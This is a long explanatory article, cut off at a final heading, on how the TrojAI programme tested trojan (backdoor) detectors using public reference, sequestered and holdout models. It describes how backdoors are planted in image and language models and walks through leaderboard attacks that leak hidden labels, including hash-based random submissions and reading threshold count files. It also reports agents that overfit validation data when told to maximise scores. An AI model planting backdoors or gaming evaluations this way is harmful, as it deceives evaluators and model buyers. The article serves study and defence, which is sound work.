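# Public reference models and sequestered test models in the evaluation of trojan detectors

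## Trojaned models, detectors and the three sets of models

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A trojan detector is a program that takes a whole trained model as input and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. Testing a detector requires models that the tester already knows to be trojaned or clean. Evaluators usually publish some of these models, with labels, so that teams can use them to build detectors, and keep the rest on their own machines for scoring.

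The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for research proposals, describes the standard example, an image classifier that learns to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds to its training data a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The classifier learns the normal task but also learns to associate yellow squares with speed limits. If a carmaker then builds the classifier into a self-driving car, anyone with a yellow sticky note can make the car run a stop sign. Without the note, the classifier works as it should, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem.

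For the attack to work, the trigger has to be rare, because one that appeared in test images or daily use would set off the misbehaviour early and alert the owner. Attackers also want a trigger they can place themselves, though a natural feature will do if it is present when they need it. *TrojAI*, a web page of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community), describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

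The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a trojaned model shows the hidden behaviour. If the classifier labels 95 of 100 stickered stop signs as speed limits, the rate is 95%. Poisoning the training data is the most common way to insert a trojan, but an attacker with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can edit them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BadEdit that does this to a language model using only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an attack success rate near 100%.

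### The buyer's problem

These detectors are meant for people who buy or download a finished model. These users have the complete model but not its training data, so they cannot defend themselves by cleaning that data. Training in-house protects developers only partly, because many adapt a public model, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. The U.S. Army Research Office therefore ruled out methods that inspect training data or training logs, compare the model with a known good copy, or rely on a person to decide whether the model is trojaned. The detector gets the model's architecture and weights, can run the model, and may get a few clean inputs, but it gets no example of a triggered input.

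It is unclear how much danger such a buyer faces today. Reese and colleagues report that trials of detection methods on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They also know of no hidden triggers in the wild, though they warn against being reassured by this. Because nobody has a collection of captured trojaned models, evaluators make their own, so a detector's score always measures its performance on trojans that the evaluators chose and knew how to plant.

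The best documented effort of this kind is TrojAI, which IARPA funded and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) dates a first announcement to December 2018. IARPA presented the programme to prospective bidders in February 2019 and called for proposals in May. Work began in 2020 and was planned to last two years. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme, adding more kinds of model and the task of removing trojans. Reese managed it in its later years, and the 2026 publication is its final report, dated 23 January. Contracted research teams submitted detectors in rounds, and outside teams could submit too. Each round was one test with its own task, population of models and leaderboard.

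Testing an image classifier on thousands of pictures takes little computation, but each data point in a test of a trojan detector is a whole model that has to be trained. Suppose that a detector is right 90% of the time in the long run. On ten models it could easily get eight or ten right by chance, while on 100 models its score will usually fall between about 84% and 96%. Benchmarks therefore use hundreds of models per task, about half of them trojaned so that a detector that always answers "clean" is right only about half the time. Over the life of TrojAI, the evaluators included 19,264 models in their datasets, roughly half of them with trojans, and left out another 28,235 that missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus.

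A network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan, or it may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs after training, can also fool clean networks. A patch that changes a clean model's answer looks much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that false positives of both kinds were a major problem throughout, even though the evaluators tried to make every model accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial inputs. A model labelled "clean" in a benchmark has had nothing planted in it, but it may still have an exploitable patch.

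### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis examines the model's parameters without running the model. The program computes statistics of each layer's weights, such as the minimum, the mean, various norms and the singular values of the weight matrices, and passes them to an ordinary classifier that has learned from labelled models which values go with trojans. A team from the University of California San Diego found one way a trojan can leave a trace in the weights. A trojan that works on every input has to send any input containing the trigger to the attacker's target class. The last layer must then accept a far wider range of features for that class than for the others, and the positive weights in that class's row add up to an unusually large sum. A standard test for a single outlier among the row sums can flag the model, with a threshold set on known clean and trojaned networks.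 Weight analysis is quick, and one pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute processed all the models of a malware-detection round in about ten minutes. It is less effective on large models, where the change is small relative to everything else in the weights, and it flags a model as suspect without showing the buyer the trigger.

Trigger inversion works from the model's behaviour. A program takes clean inputs and searches for a pattern that pushes the model's answer from one class to another, guided by gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential defence, runs this search for each class and compares the patterns it finds. A planted trigger tends to be small and easy to find this way, so a class is suspect if an unusually small patch is enough to produce it. Searching every class is slow, so a later method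 called K-Arm concentrates on the classes where the patch is shrinking fastest. Its developers report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the rounds, increasingly so as models grew. However, the search also finds natural features and adversarial patches in clean models. TopoTrigger, from a team led by the research institute SRI International, therefore passes the candidate patterns to a second program, trained on labelled models, that separates real triggers from the rest. This approach still needs example models to learn from, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number.

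### Reference, sequestered and holdout models

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) divides the evaluators' work into making reference datasets for developers and running a challenge on data that developers never see.

Reference models are the labelled clean and trojaned models that the evaluators release to the public. Teams use them to train their classifiers, set thresholds and try out ideas. TrojAI calls them the training set. Later rounds released fewer, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned model, because the evaluators wanted detectors that worked with little calibration.

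Sequestered test models stay on the evaluator's machines. A team submits its detector as a software package, the evaluator runs it on fixed hardware within a time limit, and the score appears on a public leaderboard. This is more complicated than giving teams the test models and requires considerably more software engineering from them. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST withheld the models because it wanted a tool that works unattended, and researchers with access could tune their detectors to those particular models or examine a suspicious model by hand.

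Holdout models form a second hidden set. A TrojAI team could submit about every 12 hours and saw its score each time. By keeping only the changes that raised its score, it could fit its detector to the test models without seeing them. Reese and colleagues compare this to gradient ascent done by hand. The evaluators rarely ran the holdout models, so teams could not use repeated submissions to fit their detectors to them. If a detector does much better on the test models than on the holdout models, its team has fitted it to the test models.

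All of these models come from the same source, however. The U.S. Army Research Office specified that the reference models would come from the same processes as the sequestered ones. Within a round, the sequestered models share a task and a list of classes, but each has its own training data, and each trojaned model has its own trigger, within limits that the teams know. A good score on hidden models is therefore evidence that a detector works on new models made in the same way. None of the three sets can show whether it would catch a trojan made some other way. NIST's *Results*, the documentation for the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply to the dataset in question and do not indicate the general quality of a detector.

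### Cross-entropy, ROC-AUC and the change of metric

The first main metric was cross-entropy, or log score. Write *y* = 1 for a trojaned model and *y* = 0 for a clean one, and let *p* be the probability that the detector returns. Over *N* models,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Bigr)$$

Lower cross-entropy is better. A detector scores 0 for a correct answer given with certainty and infinity for a wrong answer given with certainty. An answer of 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693, whether or not the model is trojaned. The target for the first round was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score for always answering 0.5, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020).

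ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at the order in which the detector ranks the models. It is the probability that a random trojaned model gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. For a set *T* of trojaned models and a set *C* of clean ones, with sizes *n*<sub>T</sub> and *n*<sub>C</sub>,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_T\,n_C}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in C}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(p_i=p_j)\Bigr)$$

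A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a detector classifies nine models in ten correctly, and always outputs a confidence of *c* for the models it flags as trojaned and 1 − *c* for the others. Its cross-entropy is −0.9 ln *c* − 0.1 ln(1 − *c*). If its error rate is the same on clean and trojaned models, its ROC-AUC is 0.90 for any *c* above one half.

| Confidence | Cross-entropy | Below 0.3465? | ROC-AUC |
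|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.551 | no | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | yes | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | no | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 | no | 0.90 |

The detector makes the same calls in every row. At 0.9 confidence it beats the target, but at 0.99 it fails because the one mistake in ten now has a loss of 4.6 instead of 2.3. At 0.999 it scores almost the same as a program that outputs 0.5 for every model. The expression reaches its minimum when *c* equals the detector's true accuracy, so cross-entropy rewards a detector whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Statisticians call this match calibration. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), a study of detectors built on weight analysis, interprets the metric the same way.

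With *c* at its best value, a detector of this type needs to classify about 89 models in 100 correctly to meet the Round 1 target.

Calibration is useful, but teams spent significant time on it that the programme wanted them to spend elsewhere. Reese and colleagues describe early detectors that were often correct if any answer of 0.5 or more counted as "trojaned", yet scored poorly because their probabilities were off. Teams adjusted these probabilities and also learned to clip them, which means limiting them to a set range. In the example above, clipping every answer to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the detector's score from 0.470 to 0.325, which turns failure into success without improving its ability to tell a trojaned model from a clean one. The evaluators eventually made ROC-AUC the main metric so that the score would reflect only that ability.

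Results from the first round give some support to their complaint. NIST took the five submissions that had met the target on the test models and ran them on the holdout models. Three stayed under the target, with cross-entropies of 0.225, 0.233 and 0.281, and two missed it, at 0.399 and 0.414. The weakest of the three that passed had a ROC-AUC of 0.920, close to the 0.895 of both that failed. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set, or merely learned its peculiarities, which seems fair. The two failures are weak evidence of overfitting in those detectors, because they missed the target by 0.05 and 0.07, while NIST's 95% confidence intervals for them were 0.12 and 0.13.

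The change of metric had a drawback. ROC-AUC does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are calibrated, so it can disagree widely with cross-entropy. On one of the later malware rounds, the weight-analysis pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, clearly better than chance, and a cross-entropy of 0.97, clearly worse than answering 0.5 every time. An evaluator with a hundred models can still learn something from how such a detector ranks them, but a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank it against. The buyer needs a threshold, which has to be set using models whose labels are already public.

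## Theory: why a good score on known models can mislead

A team that has built a detector can measure its accuracy on the reference models straight away, because it has their labels. A buyer needs to know its accuracy on a model from an unknown maker. That accuracy is usually lower, and the shortfall splits into three gaps. Write *A* for accuracy on a set of models, with "other" for models that someone made by a different process, such as those of another round:

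$$A_{\text{ref}}-A_{\text{other}}=(A_{\text{ref}}-A_{\text{test}})+(A_{\text{test}}-A_{\text{holdout}})+(A_{\text{holdout}}-A_{\text{other}})$$

A reference-to-test gap appears when a detector has memorised the models its team built it on. A test-to-holdout gap appears when the team has learned from repeated scores what happens to work on the test models. A round-to-round gap appears when the detector has learned to recognise one way of making models instead of the signs of a trojan. Reese and colleagues call this last failure over-specialisation and the other two "overfitting". A hypothetical detector might score 98% on its reference models, 88% on the test models, 86% on the holdout models and 60% on another round's models. Of the 38 points it loses, 10 come from memorisation, 2 from repeated scores and 26 from the change in how the models were made.

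Sequestered test models can expose the reference-to-test gap, and holdout models can expose the test-to-holdout gap. Neither can expose the round-to-round gap, because the evaluators make the reference, test and holdout sets by the same process.

### Memorising the reference models

The first TrojAI round had 1,000 reference models, whose files average about 100 megabytes each, or about 25 million weights at four bytes per weight. A detector that reads the weights directly therefore has only 1,000 labels to learn from, but 25 million numbers per model. With so many more numbers than examples, some weighted sum of the weights will almost always be positive for every trojaned model and negative for every clean one, even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect score on the reference models is thus no evidence that a detector works.

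Picking out a few promising features first does not remove the problem. Suppose a team with 200 reference models checks a million independent yes-or-no features of the weights, none related to trojans. Each feature will match the labels on 100 models on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The best of the million will match on about 134, or 67%. A majority vote of the thirty best will be right on roughly 95% of the reference models but only half of any new ones. Statisticians know a version of this as Freedman's paradox, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use it as their warning example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Freedman selected the variables that seemed related to an outcome, fitted a regression to the same data, and got apparently significant results where no relationship existed.

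Neural networks also memorise readily. To see what scores were possible, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained networks directly on test data from five benchmarks. Every network reached 100% on the two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the three language tasks.

A team can guard against fitting accidental patterns in the reference models by testing on some it has set aside, though rounds that released only a handful leave little to set aside. It can also replace the raw weights with a short list of summary statistics, which leaves fewer such patterns to find. An evaluator cannot tell how carefully a team has done either, which is one good reason to score detectors on models the team has never had access to.

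### Sampling error

A detector's first score on the hidden models is an honest estimate, but it comes from a limited sample. If the true accuracy is *a* and there are *n* hidden models, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

which is largest at 50%. TrojAI's image-classification rounds of December 2020 and February 2021 had 288 test models each, which gives a standard error of about 2.9 points at 50% accuracy. The round of August 2020 had 144, for 4.2 points. A language-model round of April 2024 had 12, for 14 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a detector that guesses at random could easily score 75% on those 12 models.

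Most machine-learning tests do not have this difficulty because their test sets are larger. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating overfitting to test data, puts the typical test set at ten thousand items or more, compared with 504 models in TrojAI's largest. With ten thousand items, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

Sampling error in both the test and holdout scores also limits what the holdout models can show. For a detector that is right 90% of the time, the difference between its scores on 144 test models and 144 holdout models has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a drop of less than 7 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the team had tried 100 unrelated versions of the detector, all equally good, and reported the one that scored best. Its test score would be too high by about 6 points on average, and the holdout comparison would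 often fail to reveal the error. Successive versions of one detector usually share most of their answers, so picking the best of them would inflate the score less.

### Learning from repeated scores

The standard error formula assumes that the detector does not depend on the hidden models. This assumption fails once a team changes the detector in response to a score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem, and the same researchers applied the theory to hidden test sets in 2015. They call an analysis adaptive when earlier results influence the choice of what to test next.

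Testing many detectors is manageable if the team fixes them all in advance. The chance that any of *k* fixed detectors has a score more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}$$

With 144 hidden models and 100 detectors, this bound puts all 100 scores within 17 points of their true values with 95% confidence. The bound depends on the number of detectors only through its logarithm, so testing more of them widens it only slightly. The highest score still tends to overstate that detector's true performance, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns, but the same 17-point limit applies.

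Adaptive choice can break the limit. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no skill at the task. Suppose a leaderboard reports accuracy on 144 hidden models, and a guesser submits 100 lists that label each model "trojaned" or "clean" by coin toss. In a sequestered test, the guesser has no access to the models but can submit a program that generates the labels on the evaluator's machine. The program computes a hash of each model's file and answers "trojaned" if the hash is odd. Changing the hash function gives a new list.

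Each list is right on 72 of the 144 models on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so scores differ from 50% by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The guesser then inverts every list that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 45% into 55%. All 100 lists now score at least 50%, and their average is 53.3%.

The guesser's last submission takes a majority vote of the 100 lists on each model. Each list is right about a given hidden model with probability 0.533, so the number of correct votes has a mean of 53.3 and a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right if more than 50 votes are correct (with a coin toss for a tie), which happens about 75% of the time, so the leaderboard shows roughly 108 correct answers out of 144. On new models the lists are still coin tosses, because no score depended on those models, and the vote is right half the time. The reported accuracy is therefore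 25 points too high, well above the 17 points that the bound allows for detectors fixed in advance.

For *k* lists and *n* hidden models, the apparent accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result of 100 random lists for several sizes of test set.

| Hidden models | Standard error at 50% | Best single list of 100 | Majority vote of 100 lists |
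|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 points | 85% | 99% |
| 144 | 4.2 points | 60% | 75% |
| 288 | 2.9 points | 57% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51% | 53% |

With 10,000 hidden items the guesser would need about 7,100 submissions to reach 75%.

Blum and Hardt use a slightly weaker version, in which the guesser throws away the lists that scored below half. This version reaches about 68% on 144 models. They prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). They also tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The submission's public score was far too good, and it did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

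No honest team works like this, but the example shows how much information the scores can leak and gives a worst case that an evaluator may want to plan for.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer submissions. Cutting the number of lists from 100 to 25 lowers the majority vote's score on 144 models from 75% to 63%. TrojAI's interval of about 12 hours between submissions would stretch the 100-list attack over about 50 days. However, limits also give honest teams fewer chances to find bugs and learn which ideas work, and a team can evade them if it can register under several names.

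Reporting coarser scores stops a crude attack, in which a participant changes one answer at a time and infers its label from whether the score rises or falls, but it hardly affects the majority vote. Suppose the leaderboard rounds accuracy to the nearest ten points. About four in five of the guesser's lists then score 50%, and the guesser drops them. The remaining fifth have the most informative scores, and a vote among those alone still reaches about 75% accuracy on 144 models. Blum and Hardt found that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which gives no protection.

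Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Even without a margin, only about five of 100 random lists would set a record, so the guesser learns far less from the scores. When Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder, the reported score stayed within the error they would expect from picking the best of the random lists. On 144 models, that error would be about 10 points.

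The Ladder hides small improvements. If a detector is right on 90% of 144 models and the margin is one standard error, or 2.5 points, a change that catches three more trojans gains about 2.1 points and leaves the leaderboard as it was. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin by comparing each new submission with the previous best item by item, so it can credit a smaller gain when the two disagree on few items. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition through this version, and the ranking barely changed.

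An evaluator might go further and tell teams only whether a submission beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this on AI agents that do machine-learning research. Across eight datasets, agents with this yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, which suggests that honest developers may lose little. The paper also proves an error bound for such feedback. With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh, with 95% confidence. With 144 items, the size of TrojAI's test set, the same formula gives 14 and 28 points. Yes-or-no feedback would still leak less than full scores on a test set that small, but the guarantee is too weak to be much use.

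Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, that compares each submission's performance on the training data and the hidden data. If the two agree closely, it only confirms this; otherwise, it releases a value with calibrated random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter alternative that returns only yes-or-no answers. Thresholdout needs a reference set large enough to give a meaningful score, so for trojan detectors it would be nearly useless in a round that released one clean and one trojaned model.

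Two results show limits of the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant holds many accounts, the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder also protects less well when a leaderboard reports several scores. A submission that is not the best overall may still be the best on some weighting of the scores, so many more submissions set a record and release information. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, with thousands of submissions each. When the leaderboard released only new overall records, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials on average. When it released the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every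 task, the figure was 95%. Publishing separate scores for each kind of trigger or architecture would be very useful to honest teams, but it carries some of this risk.

TrojAI's main safeguard, the holdout set, reveals this kind of overfitting but does not prevent it. It required 5,028 models, about a quarter of the programme's total, and five datasets, including all three for large language models, had no holdout models. A holdout set also becomes a less reliable test if the evaluators keep reporting scores on it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using the old one as a validation set after each round of a challenge. TrojAI's use of new models in each round had a similar effect, but required training them.

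### How often teams overfit in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), the largest study of such overfitting in practice, examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits its test data much as TrojAI does. Participants see their scores on a public part throughout the competition, and their scores on a private part decide the winner at the end. A large drop from public to private score would suggest that participants had fitted their entries to the public part.

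They found very few such drops. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and was negative about as often as positive. In the four most popular competitions, the difference was about one point at most among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Five competitions had larger average gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random, and the other four had very small test sets or data from very few people. The study suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting.

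TrojAI's test sets fall far below that minimum, so the reassurance does not necessarily apply to them. But small test sets did not always produce gaps. Roelofs and colleagues list a competition with only 300 public test images and 1,634 submissions that was not among the five outliers. For the busiest competition, with 35,247 submissions, the paper's main text gives 249,344 public examples, but its appendix gives 696. If the appendix is right, that competition showed almost no sign of overfitting even though its test set was not much larger than TrojAI's.

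TrojAI teams also had more reason to tune to the test models than Kaggle competitors have to fit the public part of a test set, because the TrojAI test models determined the official results. A Kaggle competitor who fits the public part risks losing the prize, which is decided on the private part.

Later work mostly supports the Kaggle result for ordinary development. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of them. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and, in each run, compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark by a statistically significant amount, but the gain was usually smaller than the variation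 between runs. The ranking of models barely changed as long as all of them were tuned on the test set. Both methods picked the same setting in nearly half the runs on one image benchmark, but much less often on a language task with smaller test sets, where the gain was also larger relative to the noise.

The reason ordinary development does so little damage is less certain. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who look only for clear improvements over their previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are short combinations of familiar choices, with little room to encode the quirks of a test set. In their experiments, a fresh agent could largely reproduce another agent's result from a 32-token description, without access to the validation data. Both explanations seem plausible for a team trying to build a good trojan detector,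 but neither covers a developer who optimises for the score itself. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Automated developers may also overfit without being told to. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Even with 10,000 test items, one of the methods it tested accepted 71 false improvements. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal model development runs into the weakness their attacks exploit.

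The evidence from TrojAI is similar to that from Kaggle. Reese and colleagues compared how one round's detectors performed on the three sets of models. They found signs that the detectors had memorised reference models, but the detectors did not perform significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models. Given the sampling errors above, this result rules out large effects but not gaps of a few points.

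### Models from another process

Training more hidden models makes a score more precise, and protecting the scores keeps it unbiased, but neither reveals whether a detector relies on a quirk of how the evaluators train their models. Suppose the evaluators train their trojaned models a little longer than their clean ones because the trigger takes time to learn. A detector could use the size of the weights to identify the models with extra training, without detecting the trojan itself. It would do equally well on reference, test and holdout models, but it would fail on a trojaned model from an attacker who stopped training early.

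The outlier Kaggle competition, whose organisers had not split the data at random, is a small example of this. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that such differences between populations may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets. Fregonara and colleagues describe a larger example from image recognition, in which other researchers built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original collection procedures. The models kept their ranking, but their accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed slightly from the old ones.

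Those researchers were trying to copy the original process, but an attacker has no reason to copy NIST's and may choose a different architecture, trigger or way of inserting the trojan. To measure the round-to-round gap, an evaluator has to run a detector on models made under different rules, and the detector must be able to accept those models as input. TrojAI could do this for three of its image-classification rounds, which shared a task, but it could not run an image detector on a language model.

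## How a sequestered test is run

Each TrojAI team submitted a working program, so the evaluators could run one detector on several sets of hidden models. This also meant that NIST had to run outside research code on models it wanted to keep secret, and the teams had to write code that would work without them there to fix it.

### From the team to the server

A team that wants its detector tested registers with NIST, names a contact person at its institution, and packs the detector into a Singularity container. This is a single file that holds the program and every software library it needs, so that it should run the same way on another machine. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST chose Singularity over the better-known Docker because it does not need administrator rights and its single file is easy to copy and archive. NIST also publishes an example container as a template.

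The team then uploads the file to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account. NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for participants, requires the file name to include the leaderboard and the set of models. A team can share one file for each combination, and NIST ignores files from unregistered addresses.

Teams submit their containers through Google Drive because NIST's policy forbids incoming connections to the test server. About every ten minutes, a program on the server checks the Drive account and adds any new container to a queue. If a team replaces its container while it is still in the queue, the server runs the newer version.

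A sensible team first sends its container to the Smoke Test Server for a trial run on a few public models, with a 30-minute limit. The trial uses the same hardware and software as the official test, so it should reveal a missing library or a wrong file path before the team makes an official submission. The team can then choose between two kinds of run on the hidden models. A "test" run gives the official result, and NIST first checks that the container meets its software requirements. A "dev" run uses the same hidden models but skips those checks.

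### Inside the virtual machine

When a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own share of the processor, memory and disk) becomes free, the server copies the container into it. The server cuts the internet connection before the container starts. The container can read the hidden models but not change them. Afterwards, the server copies the results out and releases the machine for the next job.

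NIST does not inspect the submitted code, which Reese and colleagues call "somewhat untrusted", but this isolation prevents a faulty or malicious container from damaging the host or interfering with another team's run. It also protects the hidden models, because a detector with network access could send copies of them to its team.

The server calls the container once for each hidden model. In the first four rounds, it gave the detector the model file, a few clean example images of each class, an empty folder for temporary files, and a place to write its probability. For text models, the server added the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. From Round 9, a language round of January 2022, detectors could also use the round's reference models during the test. From Round 10, they also received the original clean dataset to which the evaluators had added triggers.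 Few buyers would have this dataset, so in this respect the later image rounds were easier than the situation they were meant to imitate.

Calling the container separately for each model keeps the test closer to a buyer's position. If a team had all 144 test models from August 2020 at once, it could rank them by suspicion and label the top 72 "trojaned" without setting a threshold, because it knows that about half are trojaned. But the container receives one model at a time, and the server deletes its temporary folder after each call, so the detector needs a threshold that it can apply to each model separately.

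If the detector crashes, runs out of time or writes something other than a number, NIST records a probability of 0.5 for that model. A detector that is correct and completely certain on half the models, but doesn't finish the rest, has a cross-entropy of 0.3466 (half of 0.693), which misses the Round 1 target by about 0.0001. If the same default applies to ROC-AUC and the detector finishes half of each class, it scores 0.875. It ranks three quarters of the pairs of trojaned and clean models correctly, and the rest are ties because neither model has an answer. Both metrics therefore penalise a missing answer less than a confident mistake, even though an unfinished scan gives a buyer no information about the model.

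### What the team gets back

NIST posts the score on the leaderboard with the running time and any error codes. It also sends the team a log that lists the models for which the detector gave no answer. In a trial run, the log includes whatever the container printed. NIST suppresses this output in official runs because a detector could otherwise print the weights of a hidden model or a description of its trigger. So if the detector fails on one unusual model in an official run, the team learns that an answer is missing but cannot read the error message.

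The team also receives a file listing the number of trojaned and clean models on each side of every probability threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. The team can use these counts to plot its detector's errors, but it can also subtract each row from the next to find how many trojaned and clean models fall in each band of probabilities. On a small test set, this nearly reveals the labels.

A team could submit a container that ignores trojans and hashes each model's file, as in the leaderboard attack described earlier, but uses the hash to assign the model one of 100 probabilities. With 144 hidden models, one or two would share each probability on average, and the results file would show whether they are trojaned. The team could then submit a second container that computes the same hash and gives each model the majority label of the models that share its probability. This container would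 be right on about 80% of the hidden models, after only one submission to collect the information. The earlier attack, which used only accuracy scores, needed 100 submissions to reach 75%.

Honest teams have little reason to do this, and testing on holdout models would expose it because the learned labels would be useless there. Still, suppressing the logs did not make the test models fully secret. NIST could have prevented most of the remaining leakage by reporting results at only a few thresholds, though this would have made the error curve rougher.

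### The hardware and the time limit

Every detector in a round runs on the same hardware, so a team with a large computing cluster has no advantage during the test. In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues describe the programme's original server and mention a later upgrade, but do not say when it happened. NIST's *System Architecture*, an undated documentation page, appears to describe the upgraded server, because the server on that page runs four jobs at once and the report lists four new graphics processors.

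| Resources for each detector | Original server | NIST's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | one V100, 32 GB | one A100, 40 GB |
| Processor cores | 10 | 15 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 112 GiB |
| Temporary disk space | 4 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Official runs at once | 4 | 3 |
| Trial runs at once | 2 | 1 |

The graphics processor's 40 GB of memory limits which methods a team can use. TrojAI's language models have up to 9 billion parameters, and at two bytes per parameter, loading a model of that size takes 18 GB. Trigger inversion needs more memory for the gradients that guide its search.

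The documentation limits an official run to 36 hours in total, which averages 15 minutes per model for a set of 144 and 4.5 minutes for a set of 480. The server kills the job as soon as the time is up. A detector that spends hours on one difficult model leaves less time for the others, so a careful team sets its own limit per model.

The time limit varied by round. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, announced that NIST was raising it from 24 to 36 hours because the number of test models was increasing from 144 to 288. This reduced the average time per model from 10 minutes to 7.5. NIST's documentation for a later language-model round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, set a limit of 30 minutes per model, or six hours for all 12 test models.

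A time limit favours weight analysis over trigger inversion. Most of the computation for a weight classifier happens before the test, when the team trains it on the reference models. During the test, it only has to compute some statistics for each model and make a prediction. Trigger inversion does most of its computation during the test and has to repeat it for every model. Many TrojAI triggers also affected only one source class, which they turned into one target class. To find such a trigger in a classifier with 20 classes, a simple search would have to try 380 pairs of source and target classes. With 7.5 minutes per model, it would have about 1.2 seconds for each pair.

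The time limit helps explain why teams worked on faster searches like K-Arm. Reese and colleagues still judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, but the limit favored versions that search cleverly over versions that search thoroughly. A buyer who needs to check one important model could let a detector run for a week, and a TrojAI score gives little indication of how well such a slow, thorough search would do.

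Large language models make the problem worse. In October 2024, TrojAI ran a round in which teams had to remove trojans from language models. The seven entries on its leaderboard took about 4.5 to 19 hours for 21 test models, or 13 to 54 minutes per model. Removal is a different task from detection, but these times suggest how much computation thorough work on one language model can take.

### How often a team can submit

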